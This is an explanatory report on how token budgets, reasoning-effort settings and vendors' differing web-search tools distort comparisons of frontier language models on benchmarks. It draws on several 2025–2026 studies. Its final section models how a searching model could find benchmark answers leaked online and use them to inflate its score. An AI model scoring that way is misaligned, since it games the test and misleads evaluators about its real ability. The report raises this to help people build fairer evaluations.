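The best evidence on budgets comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The paper tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, three generations from each of two vendors. All six models used the same harness on five main benchmarks: FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many academic fields), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a second model grades against doctors' criteria).

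The researchers fixed the effort level at xhigh for the Claude models and high for the OpenAI models, and capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call. They varied the token budget for the whole task, with maximums ranging from 5 million to 30 million tokens, including both input and output. When a conversation grew too long, the harness replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers to one task, but the harness ended the run if the model kept submitting the same answer. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other, it was told only that the harness had saved the answer. Each model attempted every task five times in each condition.

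From these runs the researchers drew score curves. For each run i, let s be its final score and κ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and S(t) is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all the runs. Suppose one run solves its task after 200,000 tokens, a second after 3 million, and a third never does. The curve is at zero until 200,000 tokens, then at one third, and at two thirds from 3 million onwards. One set of long runs thus gives an estimate for every smaller budget, provided that the model would have worked in the same way with less to spend.

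The next table compares the score at the usual published budget, or the highest one where published budgets vary, with the score at the largest budget tested. The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased, which roughly estimates the gain from using ten times as many tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Increase | Gain in points ± spread across models | Gain per tenfold increase |
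|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, but the budget also grew very little. The gain per tenfold increase in budget is 9.2, close to FrontierMath's. That figure is a crude extrapolation from a small increase, but McFadyen and colleagues also found that all six models were still improving when they reached the 10-million-token cap. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

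AISI's own summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, gives much larger gains for software because it starts from a smaller budget. In it, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The paper starts from the most generous published budgets, 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, by which point models have already made most of that gain. Both results are right, and the more useful one for an evaluator is the one whose starting budget is closest to their own.

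The spreads matter as much as the averages. A gain of 11.9 points with a spread of 10.4 means that some models gained a lot from the larger budget and others very little. If all models gained equally, a small shared budget would lower every score but leave the gaps between models unchanged. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the budget changes those gaps too. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, however, because it is based on only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points.

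These curves show higher scores than an ordinary benchmark run would. A run gets credit if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later changes its answer, whereas most benchmarks accept only one answer. Allowing repeated submissions added between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback also raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which was 15.5 points when models were told whether they were right and 8.3 when they weren't. The condition without feedback is closer to an ordinary exam.

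The curve also can't go down, because a run never loses credit under the scoring rule. It therefore can't show a decline like Opus 5's on FrontierCode, where extra work lowers the score.

Scores can vary even with a fixed token budget, because an evaluator can spend it on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The solve rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. HealthBench scores therefore rise sharply with more attempts, although they barely change with a longer one. Part of the reason is surely the generous scoring rule, which requires only one success in ten attempts.

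### How a budget cap can distort a trend

Token budgets matter even more for claims about the speed of progress. AISI measures models' cybersecurity skill by time horizon, the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

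Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates that models need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

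Suppose an old model can handle one-hour tasks and a new one can handle eight-hour tasks, but the budget runs out on anything longer than two hours. The evaluator measures horizons of one hour and two hours, and reports one doubling instead of three. Although both models have the same cap, it hides most of the progress because it limits only the new model.

AISI found this effect in its own data. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A doubling time that appeared to be five months at the lower budget would be about three months at the higher one. AISI had previously published a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, using the 2.5-million-token cap, and had warned that the cap might understate what models could do.

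Crediting any correct submission is less of a problem here than on an exam, because the model has to find a hidden piece of text, and a real attacker would also know when they had found it. The result may not apply to other fields, though. AISI has tested the link between human time and tokens only in cybersecurity and software, and individual tasks deviate widely from it.

### How large the confound can be

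The ranking of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 on CursorBench 4.0 depends on the reasoning setting. Both models default to medium, where Argon leads 52.8% to 52.5%. At high, Opus leads 56.0% to 52.9%, and with each model at its top level, Opus leads by 4.9 points.

The default comparison sets both models to medium, but Argon used 2.7 times as many tokens as Opus at that level, so the matching labels don't make the comparison fair. Opus uses about as many tokens at xhigh as Argon does at medium, and at xhigh it scores 56.0%. This match is only approximate because vendors divide text into tokens differently, but comparing by cost gives the same ranking. Opus at high costs less per task than Argon at medium and scores 3.2 points more.

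By default, Opus 5.5 runs at medium reasoning and Opus 5 at high, and the same data show how much this can distort a comparison between them. On CursorBench 4.0, Opus 5.5 scores 3.5 points lower at medium than at high, so comparing the models at their defaults would understate the improvement by that much. On FrontierCode, the same comparison could overstate the improvement, since Opus 5.5 scores best at medium.

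Above low effort, a mismatch of one reasoning level usually shifts scores in these tests by 0 to 3.5 points. The exact figures aren't very stable. Going from high to xhigh didn't change Opus 5.5's score on CursorBench 4.0 but added 2.2 points on version 4.1. Even 2 points is large compared with the gaps between leading models. In Cursor's results for version 4.1, the entries ranked 5th to 16th are within 6.8 points of each other, and Opus 5.5 ranks 8th, 11th and 16th at three different levels.

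Larger mismatches in reasoning effort, or harder benchmarks, produce larger errors. Between low and max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's score differs by 10 points on the Intelligence Index, and Opus 5's differs by about 18 on FrontierBench. Benchmarks tend to be sensitive to effort when a model can keep making progress by searching, testing its work and correcting mistakes, and when scores are well below the maximum. Examples are FrontierMath, TerminalBench, FrontierBench, AISI's cybersecurity tasks and ARC-AGI-3 under its standard harness. Humanity's Last Exam is also sensitive, although its questions give a model fewer ways to check its answers. ARC-AGI-1 is now too easy for effort to make much difference to the best models' scores.

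The evidence that HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro scores are stable covers only budgets above the usual ones. McFadyen and colleagues held effort fixed throughout, so their flat curves don't rule out a difference between low and high effort.

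## What does "web search on" mean at each vendor?

The label "with web search" in a results table means only that the evaluator allowed the model to search. The model may have answered some questions from memory and read dozens of pages for others. How much it searches and reads depends largely on the native search tool, which the vendor runs itself and offers as an option in its API. The evaluator turns the tool on with a line in the request, and the vendor's servers carry out most of the search.

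### A search from start to finish

With web search on, the model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude looks up things such as news and current prices, but answers questions about topics such as established facts, mathematics and basic science directly. Claude may therefore rarely search on a test like GPQA-Diamond, even with search on. The evaluator can encourage searching through the prompt. OpenAI also has a setting that forces the model to use a tool, and the search model in its older Chat Completions interface retrieves information from the web before every answer. Perplexity has an optional classifier that decides whether to search. The programming library LlamaIndex leaves this classifier off by default.

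Next, the model writes one or more search queries for each question. In an example from Google, a model searches for both "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and the score of the final. The evaluator can influence the wording only through the prompt, which is reasonable in a model comparison because writing good queries is part of a model's skill.

The vendor's search service then determines which pages are in the index, how to rank them, how many to return and which passages to extract. The evaluator can often restrict the search to certain websites. OpenAI's search uses live pages by default, but the evaluator can also limit it to stored copies.

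OpenAI offers two settings that partly control how much of this text reaches the model. `search_context_size` can be low, medium or high, and the levels don't correspond to an exact number of tokens or sources. `return_token_budget` controls a cap on the text that the tool can return over a whole run. OpenAI gives no figure for the cap, but recommends removing it for evaluation runs that have to inspect many pages and might otherwise stop early. Keeping the default cap could therefore lower scores on the hardest research questions. Search is also limited to a context window of 128,000 tokens, even for models with a larger one.

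At Anthropic, how much of the search results the model reads depends on which version of the search tool the request specifies. The oldest version loads every result into the model's context. With the two later versions, recent Claude models by default write and run code that filters the results before they enter the context. Google Cloud's managed Claude service supports only the oldest version, so the same Claude model may read filtered results in one evaluator's test and unfiltered results in another's.

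Sometimes the model reads a summary of the search results instead of the results themselves. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the Gemini API processes the results and gives the agent a generated summary with links, according to *Web search tool (google_web_search)*.

If an excerpt doesn't contain the answer, the model may need the whole page. OpenAI's search tool lets reasoning models open pages and look for text within them, and xAI's *Web Search* describes a tool that also browses pages. Anthropic provides page fetching as a separate tool, and Google has a separate tool for reading pages at URLs that the developer supplies. An evaluator who switches on only web search may therefore let some models, but not others, read whole pages.

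The model then searches again or answers. It normally decides when it has enough information, but a limit can stop it sooner. Anthropic's `max_uses` caps the number of searches in a turn, and a direct search beyond the cap returns an error. OpenAI's `max_tool_calls`, listed in *Create a model response*, caps total calls across all built-in tools, and the API ignores any further attempts. Anthropic's API can also pause a long search and return an unfinished response. The harness has to send that response back so the model can continue. Otherwise, it will grade an incomplete answer.

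### Settings, defaults and prices

The table reflects the vendors' documentation as of November 2026. "Not documented" means the vendor's pages on its search tool describe no such setting or output, and a dash marks a cell with no confirmed value. Prices come from the OpenAI and Google price lists, xAI's *Pricing* and Anthropic's search page.

The Perplexity column describes Perplexity's Search API, which returns results to the evaluator's own program instead of running inside a model's response. The column's values come from TanStack's *Perplexity Search* and a related TanStack page, which document a software library that connects to the API, and from Glama's *Search the Web*, a directory entry for Perplexity's own search server. The documentation for LangChain, another software library, lists a date filter for Google's search tool, but Google's guide doesn't mention this filter.

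| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Perplexity (Search API) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of retrieved text | `search_context_size`: low, medium, high; default medium. `return_token_budget`: standard cap by default, or unlimited | not documented | not documented | `max_results`: 1–20, default 10. `max_tokens_per_page`: default 1,024 | not documented |
| Limit on searches | `max_tool_calls`, for all built-in tools together; default not documented | `max_uses`; default not documented | not documented | the evaluator's program decides | not documented |
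| Domain filter | up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked | allowed or blocked, not both | not documented | up to 20, allowed or blocked | up to 5 allowed or 5 excluded |
| Date filter | not documented | not documented | time range, according to LangChain | hour to year, or after a given date | not documented |
| Queries returned to the caller | usually | yes | yes | the caller supplies them | yes, as tool-call arguments |
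| Pages returned to the caller | all addresses consulted, on request | addresses and titles of results | addresses of cited pages | addresses and titles of results | citations |
| Retrieved text returned to the caller | documented only for image results | encrypted, except short quotations | not documented | snippets | not documented |
| Price per 1,000 searches | $10 plus tokens | $10 plus tokens | $14 on Gemini 3 models, after 5,000 free a month | – | $5 plus tokens |

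Only the Perplexity column gives amounts in tokens. At its server's defaults, one search returns up to 10 results of up to 1,024 tokens each, for a maximum of about 10,000 tokens. Perplexity's Sonar models, which combine search and answering in one service, instead accept a `search_context_size` of low, medium or high, as Glitch9's *Class PerplexityWebSearchOptions* shows. OpenAI uses the same parameter name and levels, but the two companies may retrieve different amounts of text at each level.

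The vendors don't all charge by the same unit. Anthropic charges once per search, however many results it returns, and doesn't charge for a search that fails. Google charges for each query on Gemini 3 models, so the Euro 2024 example counts as two. On Gemini 2.5 and older models, it charges for each prompt. Basu Mallick and Schmid announced the change from $35 per 1,000 prompts to $14 per 1,000 queries. A prompt that triggers three queries now costs 4.2 cents in search fees instead of 3.5, and a prompt that triggers one costs 1.4 cents.

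### What an evaluator can see afterwards

The records show whether a model searched and usually what it searched for, but they show much less about what it read. Anthropic encrypts the text of each result, so the harness can send it back in later requests but the evaluator can't read it. The only readable passages are quotations of up to 150 characters that accompany the citations. If a Claude model gives a wrong answer after searching, the evaluator often can't tell whether the search service missed the fact or the model misread it. The difference matters in a model comparison because a missed fact would be a fault of the product but not necessarily of the model.

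Lists of addresses can also help an evaluator check whether a model may have found the benchmark's answers online. OpenAI can return every address the model consulted, and notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations. An evaluator can search it for pages that publish the questions. Google's documented response lists addresses only for citations, so if a model read a leaked answer on a page it didn't cite, that page would not be listed.

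Failed searches are also easy to miss. When a search fails at Anthropic, for instance because the evaluator has exceeded a rate limit, the API still returns a success status and puts the error inside the response. A harness that checks only the status could record a run with no working search as a run with web search on. An administrator can also restrict which domains an organisation's requests can search, and that setting doesn't appear in the evaluator's code.

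### Why the table has no common setting

An evaluator would need a setting that all the vendors share to give every model the same retrieval depth. OpenAI has a setting for the amount of text, Anthropic has one for the maximum number of searches, and Google and xAI document neither. The two settings aren't interchangeable, because OpenAI's doesn't limit the number of searches and Anthropic's doesn't control how much text each search returns.

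A library that offers one interface to every vendor doesn't solve this. LiteLLM, one such library, drops `search_context_size` from requests to xAI because xAI doesn't support it, according to its *Web Search* documentation. A script that sets `search_context_size` to low for every model would run OpenAI's models at low and xAI's with whatever amount of search context xAI supplies.

Limits on the number of searches are also hard to match. OpenAI's limit includes calls to other built-in tools, such as the one that runs code, while Anthropic's counts only searches, including failed ones. If a turn continues over several requests, searches from earlier requests normally count towards Anthropic's limit, but not if Claude ran them through the filtering code that newer versions of the search tool use by default. A long task could therefore include more searches than the evaluator intended.

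OpenAI's limit may not always have worked. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports setting the limit to 5 for two deep research models and often seeing more than 100 completed searches. This is one customer's account of older models, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem. Evaluators can check by counting the searches in each response.

Even when a search limit works, it only sets a maximum, and models differ in how often they search below it. Anthropic says a question about a single fact typically takes 1 to 3 searches, while research that compares several things takes 10 or more. APIYI, a company that resells API access, measured one search per question for a Gemini Pro preview, two for a Flash-Lite model and four to seven for Gemini 3.5 Flash. APIYI's figures are informal, but they suggest that models from the same vendor can search very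 different amounts with the same search tool.

Differences in reasoning effort, including default effort, add to the variation because Claude models make fewer tool calls at lower effort. OpenAI recommends high or xhigh effort for multi-step research but doesn't say how many searches to expect at each level.

The number of searches can also change without any change in the evaluator's script. In another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that GPT-5's searches increased tenfold while the customer's code stayed the same, and that the logs showed most of the calls were empty. If that is right, the extra searches added hardly any evidence, so search counts are not a reliable measure of retrieval depth either.

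Even if an evaluator got every vendor to return ten excerpts of 400 tokens, the evidence would still differ. One vendor's index may contain the page with the answer while another's doesn't, or both may find the page but extract different paragraphs from it. OpenAI's search can also draw on live third-party feeds for sports, weather and finance. The evaluator can't inspect or adjust the indexes, the extraction or the feeds.

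Domain filters come closest to a shared control, since four of the five columns have them. But xAI accepts only five domains, so a common list can't be longer than that. Five websites might be enough for a test on medical guidelines, but they would be too few for a test of general research.

Naming the search setting in the results is still better than writing only "with web search". For example, a leaderboard entry on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and test results, is titled *Perplexity (search_context_size=low)*. A reader can repeat that configuration at Perplexity but not at another vendor.

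### An invented example

Suppose two models run on the same benchmark with default search settings. For an average question, model A makes 2 searches, each returning 5 results of 400 tokens. Model B makes 6 searches, each returning 10 results of 800 tokens. The evidence each model receives is

A: 2 × 5 × 400 = 4,000 tokens

B: 6 × 10 × 800 = 48,000 tokens

Both models appear in the results table as "with web search", although B received 12 times as much text. B made 3 times as many searches, got twice as many results from each, and got twice as much text from each result. Limiting both models to 2 searches would reduce B's evidence to 16,000 tokens, which is still 4 times A's. If B scores higher, the evaluator can't tell whether B is the better model or only had more to read. B might also score lower because the extra text contained errors or distractions.

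The cause of the difference also matters. If B searched more because it detected that its first results were inadequate, that is partly a skill, and a model comparison should probably credit it. But the vendor's search service may entirely determine the number of results and the length of each excerpt, in which case they are not evidence about the model.

An evaluator who can't see the retrieved text can get a misleading estimate of its amount from the billed input tokens. OpenAI bills search content at the model's token rates for current reasoning models. Anthropic counts search results as input in each search iteration within a turn, so the same text can appear in the total several times. If every result stays in the context and the model runs once after each search, A's results add 2,000 and then 4,000 input tokens, or 6,000 in total. B's add 8,000 after the first search, 16,000 after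 the second and so on up to 48,000, for a total of 168,000. An estimate based on these totals would put B's retrieved text at 28 times A's, when the true ratio is 12.

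## How much do search settings change results, and can search be held constant?

When each vendor runs its own search tool, an evaluator can't isolate the effect of retrieval depth on the score. Researchers who supply the search tool themselves can measure that effect by changing only the depth setting.

### How far the number of searches moves scores

In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) built a harness called Budget-Constrained Agentic Search (BCAS). It shows the model how many searches and tokens it has left and removes the search tool when the searches run out. They ran six models, from the small LLaMA 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o4-mini, on three sets of factual questions. TriviaQA questions often need only one document, HotpotQA questions require combining several, and 2WikiMultihopQA questions involve more complex chains of facts. Each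 search returned five passages from a fixed collection, each run had a limit of 16,000 tokens, and every model got the same prompt. The table shows the average accuracy of the six models.

| Question set | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.2% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| HotpotQA | 56.1% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.4% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 34.4% |

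McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy rises up to about three searches and then levels off. This fits the HotpotQA results well, where three of the six models did worse with unlimited searches than with three. But on the other two datasets, removing the three-search cap added 4.5 and 5.9 points.

The effect of a search cap also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini scored 85.7% with one search and 86.4% with no cap, while DeepSeek V3 went from 54.5% to 86.0%. A cap of one search therefore created a 31-point gap between two models that score about the same without it. A cap can also reverse a ranking, as when o4-mini trailed GPT-4.1-mini by 6.4 points with one search but led it by 3.4 without a cap. Giving both models the same cap doesn't establish which is better, because the ranking depends on the cap chosen.

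The effect of better search results also varied by model. On HotpotQA, McCleary and Ghawaly replaced plain keyword search with a method that also compares meanings and then re-sorts the results. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points on average, but by 1.1 points for o4-mini and 17.9 for Qwen 3 14B.

They also varied the token limit for the five models other than o4-mini, while allowing unlimited searches. On HotpotQA, average accuracy stayed between 42% and 44% at every limit from 500 to 4,000 tokens, then rose to 71% at 16,000. On the other two sets, it changed by less than 5 points. McCleary and Ghawaly suggest that HotpotQA requires more tokens for combining evidence. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why raising the limit from 500 to 4,000 made almost no difference.

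BCAS tested models that are now old, on questions with short answers in a collection known to contain them. For current models on the live web, the best figures come from the aggregator OpenRouter, which sells access to the search engines it tests. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) covers 900 questions whose answers are lists, such as every event that meets certain conditions. A response scores zero if it misses an item or adds a wrong one. OpenRouter varies the engine and the maximum number of turns (rounds of searching), and lets the models read only excerpts. Exa, Parallel and Perplexity are outside engines that any model can use. Both models below ran at high effort.

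| Search engine | Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| Exa | Claude Opus 5 | 33.3% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Parallel | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Parallel | Claude Opus 5 | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| Perplexity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.1% | 59.8% | 73.6% |
| Perplexity | Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| OpenAI's native search | GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 67.0% | 75.0% |

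Sol beats Opus 5 by 6 to 8 points on all three shared engines with one turn, but Opus 5 leads on all three by 1.5 to 3.4 points with 25 turns. Each of Opus 5's leads is small enough to be chance, but Sol's one-turn advantage is clearly gone. The reversal may not hold on other tasks, since OpenRouter ranks Sol first at 25 turns on WideSearch, which asks for whole tables of facts.

Scores on DeepSearchQA didn't level off after a few searches either. Going from 5 to 25 turns added between 8 and 19 points. Finding a complete list takes more searching than finding a single fact, so how much searching is useful probably depends on the task. The search engine mattered less than the turn cap. At 25 turns, switching engines changed either model's score by at most 6.5 points, while raising the cap from 1 turn to 25 added 27 to 42 points. Raising the cap also increased the cost of Opus 5 with Parallel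 from $0.12 to $3.32 per question.

### More reasoning doesn't replace missing information

Reasoning effort seems to matter less on web research than the number of searches. FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents, tested leading models at different effort levels on more than 150 web research tasks. It found that for three out of four models, higher effort gave "equal or worse scores while costing significantly more" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *Effort is not a difficulty setting*).

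FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy* reports results at two effort levels for two models. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 53.1% at low effort and 55.0% at high, while its cost per task rose from $0.24 to $0.55. It is probably the exception among the four, although a gain of 1.9 points on this many tasks could be chance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.4% at minimal effort and 49.9% at low. The minimal level took longer and cost about 10 cents, compared with 5 for low, even though it is the lower setting. This may be because a model that plans less makes more fruitless searches, but the figures don't include search counts.

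The same list has Claude 4.5 Opus at 54.9% with low effort. The best result of all 26 configurations was 55.0%, so if FutureSearch also ran that model at higher effort, its score rose by at most 0.1 percentage points.

FutureSearch's explanation is that extra deliberation doesn't help a model that lacks the information it needs. This fits the scores, though a proper test would vary effort and search depth together. The scores come from FutureSearch's own harness, so the pattern may not hold for native search, where effort can change how often a Claude model searches.

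### Setting the vendors' tools alike

Evaluators who want to keep native search can try to give every vendor's tool the same settings. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark from FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench, did this for 12 models with search tools. The models wrote reports on 100 research tasks from 22 fields, and a judge model compared each report with a reference report. A report as good as the reference would score 50.

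Where vendors offered the settings, Du and colleagues set `search_context_size` to high, allowed up to five search turns, and set thinking budgets to the equivalent of 16,000 tokens. They capped output at 36,000 tokens, or at the model's maximum if that was lower. They write in the main text that all the models with search tools ran at high search context, but in the results table they mark only the Perplexity and OpenAI models that way. The two Claude and two Gemini models in the table presumably received however much text their vendors supplied. The standard settings didn't apply to the four commercial research agents in the same table, from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI.

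The aligned models still behaved very differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reports averaged 32.5 citations that supported the statement they were attached to, compared with 32.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.4 for GPT-4.1. This sevenfold gap suggests that retrieval depth differed greatly, although citation counts don't measure how much a model read.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the highest overall score of the 12, at 40.7. Du and colleagues suggest this may be because it can search over several turns. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last with 28.5, so if it had the same tool, that can't be the whole explanation.

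Aligning search settings takes only a few extra fields in each request. But the evaluator is then no longer testing the defaults that customers get, and the conditions still aren't equal. Aligning settings works best between models from one vendor, where "high" at least refers to the same search tool.

### Giving every model the same search tool

The evaluator can instead switch off native search and give every model the same search tool. OpenRouter's tests with outside search engines do this on the live web. A stricter version also freezes the documents, so every model searches the same pages on every run.

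BrowseComp-Plus (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known frozen benchmark of this kind. It derives from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it look for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and searching for what was missing, after which 830 questions remained. To make the search difficult, the researchers broke each question into about seven simpler ones, ran these through Google and added the resulting pages as distractors. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

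Chen and colleagues could change the retriever, the program that picks documents for a query, while keeping everything else fixed. BM25, a classic method, matches words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. With either retriever, each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

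| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0 |
| Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 15.5% | 33.0% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 |

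Changing only the retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14.2 points and more than doubled the scores of Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. With Google's search API, GPT-5 scored 59.9%. Two equally able models could therefore score many points apart because one vendor has a better search engine.

The retriever also changed the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came third with BM25 but last of these seven with the better retriever, behind the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving every model the same search tool removes the differences between vendors' tools, but the gap between models still depends on which tool the evaluator picks. In the notation S(A, c), the retriever is part of c.

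The models still received different amounts of text. At 2,560 tokens per search, GPT-5 received up to about 56,000 tokens per question with the better retriever, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 15,000. Here, though, each model determined how many searches it ran, and the evaluator can count them exactly.

The amount of text a model can read from each search result is also a setting. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an extra tool for opening whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B, which rarely used the tool, gained only 1.3 points.

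Freezing the collection has several costs:

- The collection consists of plain text, so it leaves out interactive pages, multimedia and PDFs that the researchers' software couldn't read.
- o3 proposed the first evidence pages, which may favour documents that o3 finds easily.
- The questions that dropped out were mostly ones for which o3 or the students couldn't assemble the evidence, so the remaining 830 may be easier than the original set.
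- The researchers chose the documents around the questions, whereas a real search engine covers the whole web.

*CORE* (2026), a later study of search methods, reduces the last of these problems by also testing the BrowseComp-Plus questions on ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token web collection that other researchers built independently of the benchmark.

Replacing live search with saved web pages may not change scores much, at least for tasks whose relevant pages have already been collected. FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench uses a large store of saved pages called RetroSearch, and Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), who built it, report that agents do about as well with it as on the live web.

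### Leaving each vendor's tool alone

An evaluator comparing products can leave native search as it is and say so. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) did this in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, a study of when models decide to search. They wrote 200 questions with widely known answers and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed the models hadn't seen in training. Ideally, a model would answer the first kind directly and search for the second. They ran five models with their vendors' own tools and stated that the comparison is between products, "not between models in isolation".

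GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on 1% of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and often chose "not enough information" without searching.

When Pathirage and Srijomkwan audited their code, they found that the models hadn't all received the same prompt. The shared system prompt included an instruction to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received any of that prompt. Grok 4 Fast received it with a stray sentence about turning invoice data into JSON.

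The missing sentence could have made GPT-5 mini search more than its rivals. It probably doesn't explain the gap with Mistral Small, since Grok received the sentence and still searched on 90% of the news questions. The researchers could make this comparison only because they had checked which text each vendor's API received.

The audit also found that the harness recorded a search for Gemini 2.5 Flash whenever the API returned any response, so the study has no usable data on when Gemini searched. Claude 3.5 Haiku's search record was unreliable too. After 64% of its apparent searches on news questions, it still responded that it lacked information, sometimes because it treated the date as being in the future. The search results may never have reached its final answer.

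Faults like these are still faults in a product comparison, because customers wouldn't encounter them. Two of the deliberate settings, the sentence discouraging search and the cap of two searches for Claude, also differ from the products as delivered. A product comparison has to keep the harness from changing how the products behave, which takes nearly as much checking as a model comparison.

Some faults belong to the product rather than the model. FutureSearch's *a guide for llm assisted web research* notes that in May 2025 Claude's web tools couldn't read PDFs, which probably lowered its scores. The vendor could fix that without retraining the model. This third approach can't separate such faults from the model's own, and its results go out of date whenever a vendor updates its search.

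### A web that changes between runs

A benchmark that uses live web search changes over time because sites add, edit and delete pages, and vendors change how their search tools rank them. It can become easier when someone publishes a helpful summary, or harder when an important page disappears. If evaluators test one model in March and another in June, the date is a confound along with the search tool.

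The right answer may change too. Pathirage and Srijomkwan give the example of asking when a stock reached its highest price in the past year. The answer key was correct on the day of the article, but a model that searches properly a few months later could find a different answer and lose the point.

Running every model in the same few days reduces the problem. Du and colleagues ran their 12 models with search tools between 11 and 13 May 2025. They collected OpenAI Deep Research's reports over more than five weeks, from 1 April to 8 May, and Gemini's in three days. They published the collection dates because the vendors don't disclose when such products change. Readers can use the dates to spot a possible problem but not to correct for it. Repeating the test later under the same conditions requires saved pages.

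### Finding the answers online

Many benchmarks publish their questions and answers, and a model with web access may find them. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Han and others that found 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam had leaked on Hugging Face alone. OpenRouter runs the exam's text-only questions with live search, and its best result is 77.4%, from Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns on Perplexity. That score doesn't separate answers the model worked out from any it found online.

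Deeper retrieval increases the risk because every additional page is another chance to meet the answer. If each page has a probability p of containing it, and the pages are independent, a model that reads n pages finds it with probability

L = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that would otherwise answer a share s of the questions correctly then scores s + (1 − s)L, assuming it always uses a leaked answer.

In the earlier invented example about retrieval depth, model A read 10 excerpts and model B read 60. With p at 0.1%, L is 1.0% for A and 5.8% for B. If both models would score 50% without leaks, A scores 50.5% and B 52.9%. B leads by 2.4 points although the models are equally good.

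In practice, each search depends on the ones before it, which probably makes the danger greater. A model that pastes the question into the search box may get the page with the answer as its first result. It may be more likely to try this after running out of other ideas, so a high search cap matters most on the hardest questions.

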